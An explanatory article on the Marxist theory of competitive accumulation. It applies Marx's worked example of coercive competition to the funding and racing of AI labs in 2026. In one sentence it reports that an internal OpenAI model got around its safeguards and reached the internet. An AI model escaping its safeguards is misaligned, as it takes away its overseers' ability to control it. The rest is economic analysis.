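# Competitive accumulation: the Marxist explanation of the AI race

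## The claim and the race it explains

Competitive accumulation is a Marxist explanation of why AI companies race to build ever more capable systems. It holds that each company has to keep investing and expanding because its rivals are doing so, and that its leaders face this pressure whatever they think of the dangers. The idea goes back to Karl Marx's analysis of nineteenth-century industry. In 2025 and 2026 several writers, most of them Marxists, applied it to AI.

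They had a puzzle to explain in the events of 2026. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to reliably pursue what their makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Within days the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

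On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and by that evening Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the call, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they conceded that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

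As of December 2026, the leading American companies in the race are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are trying to catch up. On November 5, the evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. According to the Marxist article *Artificial Intelligence as Class Struggle*, five American technology companies were on course for $700 billion of AI capital spending by the end of the year.

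In the METR study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A firm guarding its lead would withhold such details, but so would one that wanted the whole field to slow down.

The labs have acted on their own warnings to some extent. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. On November 30 Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. It also promised an experimental 14-day wait before using any new frontier model for research on its successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground by slowing down. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must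 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The narrower puzzle is why people who describe the danger in such terms slow down by so little.

### The terms

*Capital*, in Marx's sense, is money or other wealth that someone invests to get more back. The money that investors put into Anthropic in the hope of a profit is capital, unlike a family's savings for next winter's heating. Marxists also call a firm "a capital" when they view it as a sum of such invested wealth, so "many capitals" means many competing firms.

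*Accumulation* means turning profit, or money raised on the promise of profit, into further investment so that the capital grows. For example, Alexander reports in *The AI arms race* that in February 2025 Amazon planned to spend around $100 billion that year, equal to about a fifth of its estimated spending on property, plant and equipment since 2008.

Marx argued that profit comes from *surplus value*, the value that workers produce beyond the value of their wages. If a worker who labels images for training an AI model adds $50 of value in a day and is paid $20, the surplus value is $30. Many economists reject this theory of profit, but the argument about the race needs only the weaker idea that firms depend on profit and investment.

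A *frontier lab* is a company, such as OpenAI, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A start-up that sells a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models is not a frontier lab.

An *AI race* is a situation in which developers go faster, or take less care, than they would if their rivals were not also advancing. A lab is racing if it cuts safety testing from two months to three weeks because a competitor is about to release a model. Fast progress alone does not prove a race, since a lab with no rivals might also move fast.

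### The argument in four premises

Marx thought that competition acts on each capitalist as an outside force which punishes anyone who falls behind. Marxists call this coercive competition. Writers who apply it to AI tend to run its steps together, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. Frontier labs operate as capitals.
2. Competition punishes a capital that accumulates less than its rivals.
3. For these firms, accumulating means building more capable systems.
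4. Leaders who decline to do so lose their funding or their place.

Therefore the race does not depend on the leaders' wishes.

Some labs do not look much like capitals. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose alongside profit. According to Berkowitz, Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing its own share sale, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Under the premise, a lab can have aims other than profit but cannot pursue them for long without offering investors a return, which is hard to dispute at the present cost of training models.

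The oldest part of the theory is the claim that competition punishes firms that fall behind, and it is the part that writers on AI most readily take for granted. An article on the South African site marxist.co.za (2025) attributes the growing AI budgets of the big technology companies to "the logic of capitalist competition". Growing budgets alone cannot establish this, because companies that all expected a large profit would also spend heavily without pressure from rivals. The claim is true only if a firm loses something by holding back. Alexander, following Marx, looks for that loss in the advantage of the first firm to mechanise, which can take a larger share of surplus value.

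Marx's theory does not require growth to take the form of more capable AI. That step depends on facts about the industry, which could change. Roberts (2026), in *AI: heading for the Holy Grail?*, cites a forecast by the research firm Rosenblatt that the technology giants will favour improved capability over reduced spending. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched or beat one of OpenAI's on tests its developers chose, at a far lower cost, and the news took $593 billion off the market value of the chip designer Nvidia, as Alexander recounts. This could be a sign that firms may also compete on price, with less need to push the frontier, or that each dollar now buys more capability, in which case a firm that already has the dollars will push further. The premise that growth takes the form of more capable AI holds as long as customers and investors pay most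 for the best model.

The conclusion depends on the last premise, because the other three show only that racing is advantageous, and a leader could still choose to slow down and accept the losses. John Ganz argues for this premise in the newsletter Unpopular Front, writing about firms that replace workers with AI. Ganz imagines a benevolent boss who automates some jobs to keep the company alive and save some of the rest. Such a boss cannot simply give up on profit, Ganz adds, because the company's bankers would object. A frontier lab's equivalent of the bankers would be the investors in its next funding round. Whether those investors would abandon a lab that slowed down is a factual question that Ganz's example does not settle.

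Together, the premises imply that the race would continue at much the same speed if every chief executive were replaced with a more cautious one. If a lab slowed down for a long time, at a real sacrifice, and still kept its investors and its position, that would count against the argument. Anthropic's delay is a small test of this kind, but it is too recent to have a result.

Several Marxists extend the argument from firms to governments. Alexander argues that most accounts of AI leave out how competition between firms has fused with competition between states. Statements by US officials lend this some support. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not.

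### Greed, recklessness and the march of technology

People often explain the race by the character of those who run it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would expose their appeals as "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit themselves. Sacks's test works only if sincere people would slow down. According to the Marxist argument, sincere people would mostly fail to, so a refusal is weak evidence of insincerity. Ganz makes a similar point in Unpopular Front: some chief executives may well be bad people, but their situation would push good ones the same way.

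Marxist writers do not always keep to this argument. Roberts writes that Altman and the other "AI moguls" will keep spending because AI that does the work of whole organisations would maximise profit. But a monopolist with the same desire for profit could take its time, so that desire explains why firms build AI, while only competition from rivals can explain why they hurry.

Some lab leaders partly agree with the Marxists. In an essay of January 2026, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz. Yet his November essay takes the opposite view, that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...". Anthropic's strategy follows from that view. It hopes to lead the field and behave responsibly, and so pull competitors into what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier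 Essay*, objects that this strategy also makes Anthropic race to superintelligence and induces others to do the same. If Mowshowitz is right, part of the race comes from a belief about who ought to lead, which is a choice that the four premises do not obviously cover.

The argument also differs from technological determinism, the view that technology advances by itself and society can only adapt. Dillow (2026), in *Marx on AI*, argues that capitalists, far more than workers, decide how technical change is applied and where it goes. The growth in data centres' electricity use, which companies paid for, supports the general point that somebody has to pay for progress. American data centres used about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2010 to 2017 and 176 by 2023, a rise that Alexander traces to the training of larger models.

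The newest evidence gives technological determinism some support. According to Lorica, METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and the researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Technology that speeds up its own development fits the determinist's view better than the steam engine did. But a company still decides to use its models for that research and pays for the chips they run on.

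None of the four premises is about danger, and Marxists who accept something like them disagree about where the race leads. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, believes that the present path leads by 2040 to artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as capable as humans across all tasks, "with all the associated risks". He accuses much of the left of denial. Wittekindt (2026), in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, calls runaway self-improvement impossible with today's technology, because bottlenecks strictly cap the pace of progress. METR's findings, published six weeks later, cast some doubt on this. According to Lorica, the group saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Acceleration is still far short of runaway self-improvement, however, and Villarreal and Wittekindt could both be right that competition drives the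 spending.

There are two other kinds of explanation for the AI race. Race models are mathematical models in which developers choose between speed and safety while competing for a prize. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios invokes, in which all would be safer if all slowed down, but whoever slows down alone loses. Structural-risk accounts trace danger to the situation and incentives that actors face, rather than to a single accident or malicious user. Martin reasons similarly in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, suggesting that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Neither explanation depends on capitalism, since two state laboratories could be in the same position. Marxists further claim that the firm that slows down loses because of what a capital must do to survive among other capitals.

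## How competition compels a firm to grow

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx explains what a firm has to do to survive competition. Chapter 12 covers why one firm's cheaper method forces its rivals to copy it, chapter 24 why a firm must keep reinvesting its profit, and chapter 25 what happens to firms that cannot keep up. Marx was writing about workshops and cotton mills, and the mechanism has to hold there before anyone applies it to AI labs.

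Marx quotes a London pamphlet of 1720 on the East India trade: if a neighbour finds a way to sell cheaply, "I must contrive to sell as cheap as he". He adds figures from which one can calculate what a firm gains by finding a way to sell more cheaply and what it loses by not doing so.

### Marx's worked example

This example uses old British money, in which 12 pence (d) made one shilling (s). A worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up 6d of what Marx calls means of production (materials and the wear of tools), so the day's output uses up 6s. The day's labour adds another 6s of value, so the articles sell at 12d each and bring in 12s. The employer has paid 6s for means of production and 5s in wages, and keeps the remaining 1s as surplus value.

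Then one employer finds a method that doubles output to 24 articles a day. Means of production now cost 12s, because twice as many articles use up twice as much, but the day's wage is still 5s. The other firms still use the old method, so the going price is still 12d. The employer's own articles contain only 9d of value each, 6d from means of production and 3d from labour. But Marx supposes that the employer has to cut the price to 10d to sell twice as many. The day's output then brings in 20s, and after 17s of costs the employer keeps 3s.

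One shilling of this is the ordinary gain the firm made before. The other two come from selling each of the 24 articles for a penny more than the value it contains. Marx calls these two shillings *extra surplus value*, the temporary additional gain of a firm that produces more cheaply than its rivals.

Marx writes that competition "forces his competitors to adopt the new method", but he does not calculate what happens to a competitor that refuses. If buyers now pay 10d for each article, a firm that still makes 12 a day must also sell at that price. It takes in 10s a day, spends 11s and loses 1s.

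Eventually other firms adopt the method, and the extra surplus value disappears because no firm produces more cheaply than the others. The price falls to 9d, so 24 articles bring in 18s, and each firm keeps 1s after costs of 17s. That is the same gain as at the start, but the daily outlay has risen from 11s to 17s. The third row of the table, and the takings and gain in the fourth, are not in Marx's text but are calculated from his figures.

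| | Articles a day | Price | Takings | Means of production | Wages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm, old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| The innovator | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A firm that keeps the old method | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | −1s |
| Every firm, new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

The first firm to adopt the method triples its gain, while a firm that refuses it loses a shilling a day and will eventually run out of money. Once the rivals have caught up, every firm is back to the 1s it started with and can earn more only by finding another method. If a firm doesn't look for one, another may, so the pressure never ends. This can be compared to a game in which each player's best move leaves nobody better off.

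The example also works without Marx's theory of profit. An article costs 11d to make by the old method and 8½d by the new one. At any price between the two, the innovator makes a profit and the firm with the old method makes a loss. Under Marx's theory of value, the price settles at 9d. Other economists would probably put it slightly higher, because investors who lay out 17s will expect more profit than they used to get on 11s. At either price, a firm that keeps the old method loses money.

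### What the example assumes

Marx holds wages at 5s a day throughout. If the innovator's workers won another 2s a day, they would receive all the extra surplus value, and the employer's surplus value would fall back to 1s. A firm still using the old method would lose 3s a day instead of 1s if it had to match the new wage.

Wages can also fall, which was Marx's main interest in the chapter. When goods that workers live on, such as shirts, become cheaper, the cost of living falls and, in time, so does the wage. In his example, necessities become so cheap that the wage drops from 5s to 3s, and every employer's surplus value rises from 1s to 3s. No employer has to intend this, since the one who cheapens shirts only wants the extra penny on each. Marx thought this explained why producers who care only about the money value of their goods keep trying to lower it, a riddle with which the eighteenth-century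 economist François Quesnay had tormented his opponents.

The example also assumes that the innovator cuts the price, but on Marx's own numbers this is not obviously the best move. After the improvement, a firm with two workers could keep both, sell 48 articles at 10d and make 6s a day. Or it could dismiss one, keep selling 24 articles at 12d and make 7s. The second option is more profitable and does not harm the firm's rivals, because the price and their sales stay the same. Rivals are in danger again once several firms have the new method, since each can then take customers from the others by cutting its price slightly, and any price above 8½d is still profitable. The pressure of competition on a firm therefore depends on how soon some firm cuts its price.

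Even a firm that adopts the method may not be safe. Suppose the trade has ten firms and each now makes 24 articles a day, or 240 in total. If buyers want only 192 at the new price, there is only enough work for eight firms. Marx describes in the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks he filled in 1857–58 while preparing *Capital*, how rival capitals drive each other to produce more than the market can absorb, "with a constant march, march!"

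Competition can also ruin a firm slowly. The historian Robert Brenner is the best-known Marxist to have built a theory of the modern economy on competition between firms. In *Competition and Class*, he describes how Japanese and German manufacturers, with modern equipment and lower wages, undercut American ones between 1965 and 1973. Over those years, American manufacturers' rate of profit on their capital stock fell by more than 40%. Some shed capacity, but many stayed in the same industry for years because they had already paid for their plant, and their specialised knowledge and ties to suppliers and customers were worth little elsewhere.

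Adapting Marx's figures shows why such firms survive. Suppose 2s of the 6s that the old-fashioned firm counts as means of production is wear on machines it bought long ago. Its daily bills are then only 9s. It takes in 10s, so it can keep going at the new price until the machines wear out. By then it will have put aside only half of what it needs to replace them. Brenner adds that in the 1970s easy credit and government deficits kept many high-cost firms in business that would otherwise have gone bankrupt. If he is right about the cause of the decline, competition did hurt the firms that fell behind, but some of them had a decade or more to respond.

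### Reinvestment, concentration and centralisation

The innovator in the example spends 17s a day, up from 11s. Any firm that wants to adopt the new method needs another 6s, plus the price of any new machine, which Marx leaves out of the calculation. A firm that earns 1s a day can save 6s in six days if its owner spends none of the profit on himself, or in twelve days if he spends half. Once the price of the product has dropped to 10d, a firm using the old method has no profit left to save. It must either have saved the money beforehand, without knowing how much it would need or when a rival would move, or borrow it.

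This connects chapter 12 to chapter 24, where Marx states the general rule. Competition compels the capitalist to "keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it", and he can extend it only by reinvesting. Marx calls such pressures "external coercive laws", although no authority issues them, and Marxists now apply this idea to AI. Marx also thought that the capital a firm needs to compete in any given line of business keeps rising as industry develops, so a sum that was once enough becomes too small even if the firm has lost nothing.

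Owners still had some room to spend. Marx calls the division of profit between consumption and reinvestment the owner's "deliberate act", and he shows how the balance shifted by citing a Dr Aikin's 1795 description of Manchester. The town's early manufacturers made low profits and lived like misers in order to expand. Even in the early eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to disapprove. By the last thirty years of the century, manufacturers were living in luxury while expanding their trade. Marx remarks that some extravagance even became a business necessity, because an owner who looked rich found it easier to get credit. The pressure to reinvest therefore seems harshest where profits are small compared with the next investment a firm has to make.

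Chapter 25 distinguishes two ways in which capitals grow. *Concentration* is the growth of a single capital out of its own profits. *Centralisation* is the gathering of existing capitals into fewer hands through takeover, the ruin of competitors or the founding of a joint-stock company. In the worked example, an innovator who reinvests 3s a day has enough after six days to run a second workshop, which is concentration. Buying out a rival that is losing a shilling a day would be centralisation, and it need not increase the total capital in the trade.

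Concentration is slow because new firms appear and families divide their property among heirs, which keeps splitting capital up again. Centralisation can be very fast. Marx argued that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for a few individual capitals to grow large enough to build one, whereas joint-stock companies pooled the money almost at once.

Marx expected larger capitals to beat smaller ones in the end. He argued that firms compete by selling cheaply, which depends on productivity, which in turn depends on scale. Some of the losers' capital passes to the winners, and the rest disappears. Smaller firms crowd into trades that large industry has not yet fully taken over, where competition becomes even fiercer. Credit can let a small firm invest money it has not saved, but it also pools savings from across society, which large firms can use to outspend small ones.

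Marx saw that if centralisation went on for long enough, a single capital would absorb all the others in its trade and have nobody left to compete with. Marxists have argued ever since about what happens before then. The sociologist John Bellamy Foster belongs to a school, associated with the magazine *Monthly Review*, that regards monopoly as the normal condition of modern capitalism. In *Is Overcompetition the Problem?*, he reviewed Brenner's work and doubted that too much competition could be the root of capitalism's troubles. In this school's view, giant firms can keep prices up by producing less, and they hold back new investment to protect the plant they already have.

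Brenner replied that competition produces giant firms, and that they go on competing through research, new products and strategic manoeuvre as well as price. The dispute is largely about whether newcomers can enter an industry. The monopoly theory holds only if entry costs so much that almost nobody can afford it. Brenner points out that low-cost producers from East Asia kept entering manufacturing industries throughout the long downturn after 1973, even though profits there were already poor. That is good evidence about manufacturing in those decades, but Foster's side could still be right about an industry with higher barriers.

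### Whether competition creates the drive or passes it on

Marx held that the pressure to accumulate comes from the nature of capital, and that competition enforces it. In the *Grundrisse* he writes that competition "executes the inner laws of capital" but "does not invent them". He was arguing against Adam Smith, who attributed the falling rate of profit to competition among capitals, but he meant the point more widely. Elsewhere in the same notebooks he describes competition as the way many capitals "force the inherent determinants of capital upon one another and upon themselves".

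The most important inner law here is that capital has no natural stopping point. People can eat only so much grain, so someone who produces in order to consume will eventually have enough, but someone who invests money to get more money never will. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx reports an example from the clergyman and economist Thomas Chalmers. A merchant with £20,000 this year wants £24,000 next year, even if money has lost so much value that the larger sum buys no more than the smaller one did. Such a merchant would want to grow even without competitors.

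The economist Giulio Palermo defends this reading in *Competition* (2017), arguing that competition can only divide up profit that already exists. The profit comes from the unpaid labour of workers, who have to work for some capitalist because they own no means of production. Another mechanism could in principle divide it up, so competition enforces capital's laws but cannot cause profit.

That is a reasonable argument about where profit comes from, but a weaker one about whether owners reinvest it. Even Palermo writes that competition forces capitalists to accumulate, and he calls it the "internal engine of innovation". He also holds that capital and competition are inseparable, a view with a basis in Marx, who wrote that capital can exist only as many capitals. If so, it may be impossible to say what capital would do without competition, because capital has never existed without it.

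Brenner instead starts from the pressure on firms to cut costs as the condition of "their very survival", and treats accumulation and innovation as results of that pressure. Many Marxists considered this heresy. David McNally complained that theories centred on competition leave out wage labour and exploitation. Ellen Meiksins Wood, a historian and political theorist, took Brenner's side. In *Horizontal Relations* (1999), she wrote that all the critics of Brenner she had read assumed a Marxist must begin with the "vertical" relation between capital and labour, and may come to the "horizontal" relation among firms only afterwards. More than one of these critics had quoted Marx's remark about executing and inventing to argue against Brenner.

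Brenner and Wood also trace competition to a deeper cause, dependence on the market. People have traded for thousands of years without having to cut their costs every year to survive. A peasant family with secure land can sell its surplus after a good harvest and eat what it grows after a bad one. They argue that many tenant farmers in early modern England, however, had to rent their land at market rates. Tenants who farmed less productively than their neighbours could not pay the rent and lost their farms. Because these tenants depended on the market to keep their land, they had to compete whether or not they wanted to get rich. According to Jacobin's *Ellen Meiksins Wood Showed Us the Irrationality of the Capitalist Market* (2023), one of Wood's most important contributions was to show that this coercive pressure is specific to capitalism.

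Some of the sharpest criticism of this account has come from within its own school, Political Marxism. Knafo and Teschke, in *The Rules of Reproduction of Capitalism*, argue that it has turned history into rigid axioms, and they call for an account that leaves more room for what people do. The English tenants may illustrate their point. Dependence on the market explains why a tenant had to find the rent, but not why he improved the soil instead of squeezing his labourers harder or joining with other tenants against the landlord. Likewise, we can know that a firm is under pressure without knowing how it will respond.

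Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) rejects the choice between the two positions. Mau takes the title from Marx's phrase for how economic need, without force, ties workers to their employers, and he extends the idea to all of society. In his account, capital has power over people because it shapes the material conditions in which they live, so that they must get what they need through the market. This power has a vertical side, workers' dependence on their employers, and a horizontal side, the competition that also binds capitalists. Mau holds that neither can be reduced to the other.

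The worked example gives Mau some support. The first firm to use the new method is under no threat, because every firm in the trade is earning a steady shilling. It adopts the method because it could earn three. In chapter 12, Marx gives the innovator a "motive" for adopting the method but writes that competition forces the other firms to adopt it. The innovator is also under compulsion in that chapter, but only to set its price below the going value. Competition therefore explains why the other firms adopt the method, while the first firm adopts it because of capital's drive to grow.

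A defender of Brenner could answer that the first firm changes its method because it expects some firm to do so and would rather be the one that gains. This answer is weak in a trade where nobody has changed the method for a century, because a firm there has no reason to expect a rival to do so tomorrow. It is stronger where methods change every year and firms are prudent to expect more change. After a few rounds of this, it hardly matters whether ambition or fear started the process.

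### What turns on the answer

Merging every firm in an industry into one would remove most of the drive to accumulate if competition creates that drive. If competition only passes the drive on, the merged firm would still want to grow, but no rival would determine how fast. Foster's school believes that monopolies do hold back investment. If they are right, even Marxists who think Brenner overstates the importance of competition must accept that it strongly affects how fast firms invest, whatever the original source of the drive.

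The answer also affects how much we can expect from a rule that binds all competitors at once. On Brenner's account, a rule that stopped any AI lab from going faster than the others would remove the main reason for haste, and the labs might even welcome it. On the other account, they would obey the rule but look for ways around it, because each would still profit from growing. Marx takes an extreme form of the second view in the *Grundrisse*, where he criticises the economist Sismondi for wanting to restrain production by custom and law, on the grounds that capital would "necessarily" demolish such artificial barriers. That is hard to reconcile with his later praise, in *Capital*, for the British Factory Acts, which limited working hours by law.

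If the pressure to grow comes from depending on the market, changing a lab's owners would not by itself remove it. Workers who bought out a frontier lab's investors but went on selling to the same customers against the same rivals would soon have to raise money and build stronger models, much as the old owners did. Replacing the owners would help only if the lab no longer had to sell in order to survive, for example because a government paid for its work out of taxes and did not mind if another company's model was better.

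## How the pressure reaches AI labs

A nineteenth-century mill owner could often pay for a new machine out of past profits. A frontier lab has to raise far larger sums before it knows what its next model will earn, because the computing power costs more than a young company can save. Competition therefore affects the lab indirectly, through its need for funding. Investors and cloud companies prefer to fund whichever lab looks likely to lead, and no lead lasts long, so the lab needs a stronger model by the time it raises money again. The accounts that Anthropic published in the autumn of 2026 make several of these claims easier to check.

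### Where the money comes from

Labs rarely disclose what it costs to train a model, but outside estimates have risen steeply. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (*tripleC*, 2026), Timcke puts the computing cost of training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at several million dollars. The estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is $50 million to $100 million, and industry projections for later models reach $1 billion per training run. Labs must also pay to run their models for customers, and they have to order chips and electricity years ahead to be sure of having them.

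On November 2 Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its S-1, the form a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. By then it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The commitments run over about two decades, so they would cost some $45 billion a year if spread evenly. The quarter's revenue was just under $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments would take about two thirds of each year's revenue, which Anthropic can afford only if it remains a very large company for a long time.

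The same accounts show how expensive it is to add computing power quickly. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2 billion charge for matching donations. A firm without rivals could have let its customers wait for cheaper capacity, but Anthropic could have lost its customers to OpenAI.

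For most of their history, the labs have relied on investors, who have paid more in each funding round. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. AlgeriaTech puts OpenAI's latest round at $122 billion. The earlier valuations in the table come from Timcke.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in early 2025 | $300 billion | $61.5 billion |
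| Valuation by mid-2026 | $852 billion | about $965 billion |
| Money raised in the latest private round | $122 billion | $65 billion |

The higher a lab's valuation, the less of the company it has to sell to raise a given sum. In March 2025 investors valued all of Anthropic at less than the $65 billion it raised in a single round fourteen months later. That round valued the company at $965 billion, so the existing owners gave up about 7% of it. At half that valuation, they would have given up more than 13%. A lab that investors believe has fallen behind must therefore sell a larger share of itself to buy the same number of chips, or buy fewer chips.

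Anthropic's cash reserves fit this account badly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. If its commitments fall due evenly, that would cover nearly three years of them even with no customers, so Anthropic clearly does not depend on constantly raising new funding. The money probably serves largely as a guarantee to suppliers, who would be unlikely to reserve hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of capacity for a company with no cash. Still, a lab with this much money has more time to respond to a setback than the word "survival" suggests.

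Some of the suppliers are also investors or rivals. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, Rijo reports, although Google trains competing models. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud and a reported contract worth $1.25 billion a month with Musk's xAI. A cloud company that invests in a lab gets part of its money back as sales. It also has reason to want the lab to keep training larger models, regardless of which lab comes first.

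Timcke explains AI investment differently. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than twenty-three times the figure for China. Timcke argues that they did so because capital has too few profitable uses elsewhere, a crisis that Marxists call overaccumulation. This may well explain why investors are so willing to fund AI, but it can't explain why a lab would hurry to spend their money. Timcke's claim that operating losses are persistent also looks weaker now that Anthropic has reported a profitable quarter, even if a loss followed.

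### How long a lead lasts

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in the lead, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting" because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the race to go public as a contest for computing power, in which the first company to list would have an immediate advantage in getting chips, data centres and staff.

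OpenAI caught up with Anthropic without selling any shares to the public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The Chinese article *从“减速”到“加油”* ("From 'slow down' to 'step on it'"; 潘, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than half of the usage from January to June on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Within about two weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI had about 65% and Anthropic about 35%, which gave OpenAI its first lead on the service in two and a half years.

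Those two shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out every other developer. OpenRouter's customers can also change models by editing a line of code, whereas a bank that has built its software around Claude would need months to switch. Data from Ramp, which manages business expenses, show a similar pattern but are no easier to interpret. They put Astra at about 13% of business spending on AI and Claude Fable at about 8%, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Anthropic also sells models other than Fable, so the 8% figure understates its share.

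Some investors told Reuters that they were reconsidering Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI to businesses. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), the company was soon considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, a week after Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down.

The episode fits the theory closely, but the penalty was milder than in Marx's workshop, where the firm with the old method loses money every day. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the third quarter, after rising by about 144% in the second (calculated from the filing). Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models were weaker than OpenAI's, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. In a market that grows this fast, a firm can fall behind and still get much bigger.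 But it may get into trouble later if it has ordered computing power on the assumption that it would grow even faster.

The size of a lab's lead also matters, because a lab with a long lead could slow down and still stay ahead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to pause for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month when the time comes to pause. This is one forum user's forecast, but events in September gave it some support.

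Evidence from the same weeks counts against the premise that growth requires more capable models. According to 潘, customers had been slow to pay for Fable, Anthropic's most expensive line, and many preferred the cheaper Opus 5. Anthropic took 75% off Fable 5.1's charge for rereading text that the model had already processed. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it was also debating whether to spend on new models or on becoming more profitable, because rising interest rates had made investors keener on early profits. These are ordinary forms of competition over price and cost, but when a more capable rival appeared, Anthropic reportedly considered releasing a more capable model. Investors still seem to reward capability most, though a year of high interest rates might change that.

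### OpenAI's change of form

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it was not at first a capital in Marx's sense. *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) described the lab's research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's backers promised $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years. It later said it had raised about $137 million in cash donations.

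OpenAI's leaders were already worried about a race. The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. But it also said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affected society. From then on, OpenAI's mission gave it the same need for computing power as a business.

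OpenAI measured itself mainly against Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. In December 2018 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, told the other founders in an email that without far greater resources OpenAI had no chance of being relevant next to Google. It needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", he wrote. OpenAI published the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission.

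In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take investors' money. It explained in *OpenAI LP* (2019) that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier.

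Five years later the cap had become an obstacle. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024), OpenAI recalled that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence. By 2024 other companies were investing hundreds of billions. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to back it, but at this scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, but under the terms it announced, the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

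Altman explained why OpenAI was dropping its profit cap in a letter to staff, published in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025). He wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". On this reasoning, a lone leader could have kept the cap, but competition made it too great a disadvantage. For a Marxist, this is a clear example of competition changing what a firm is.

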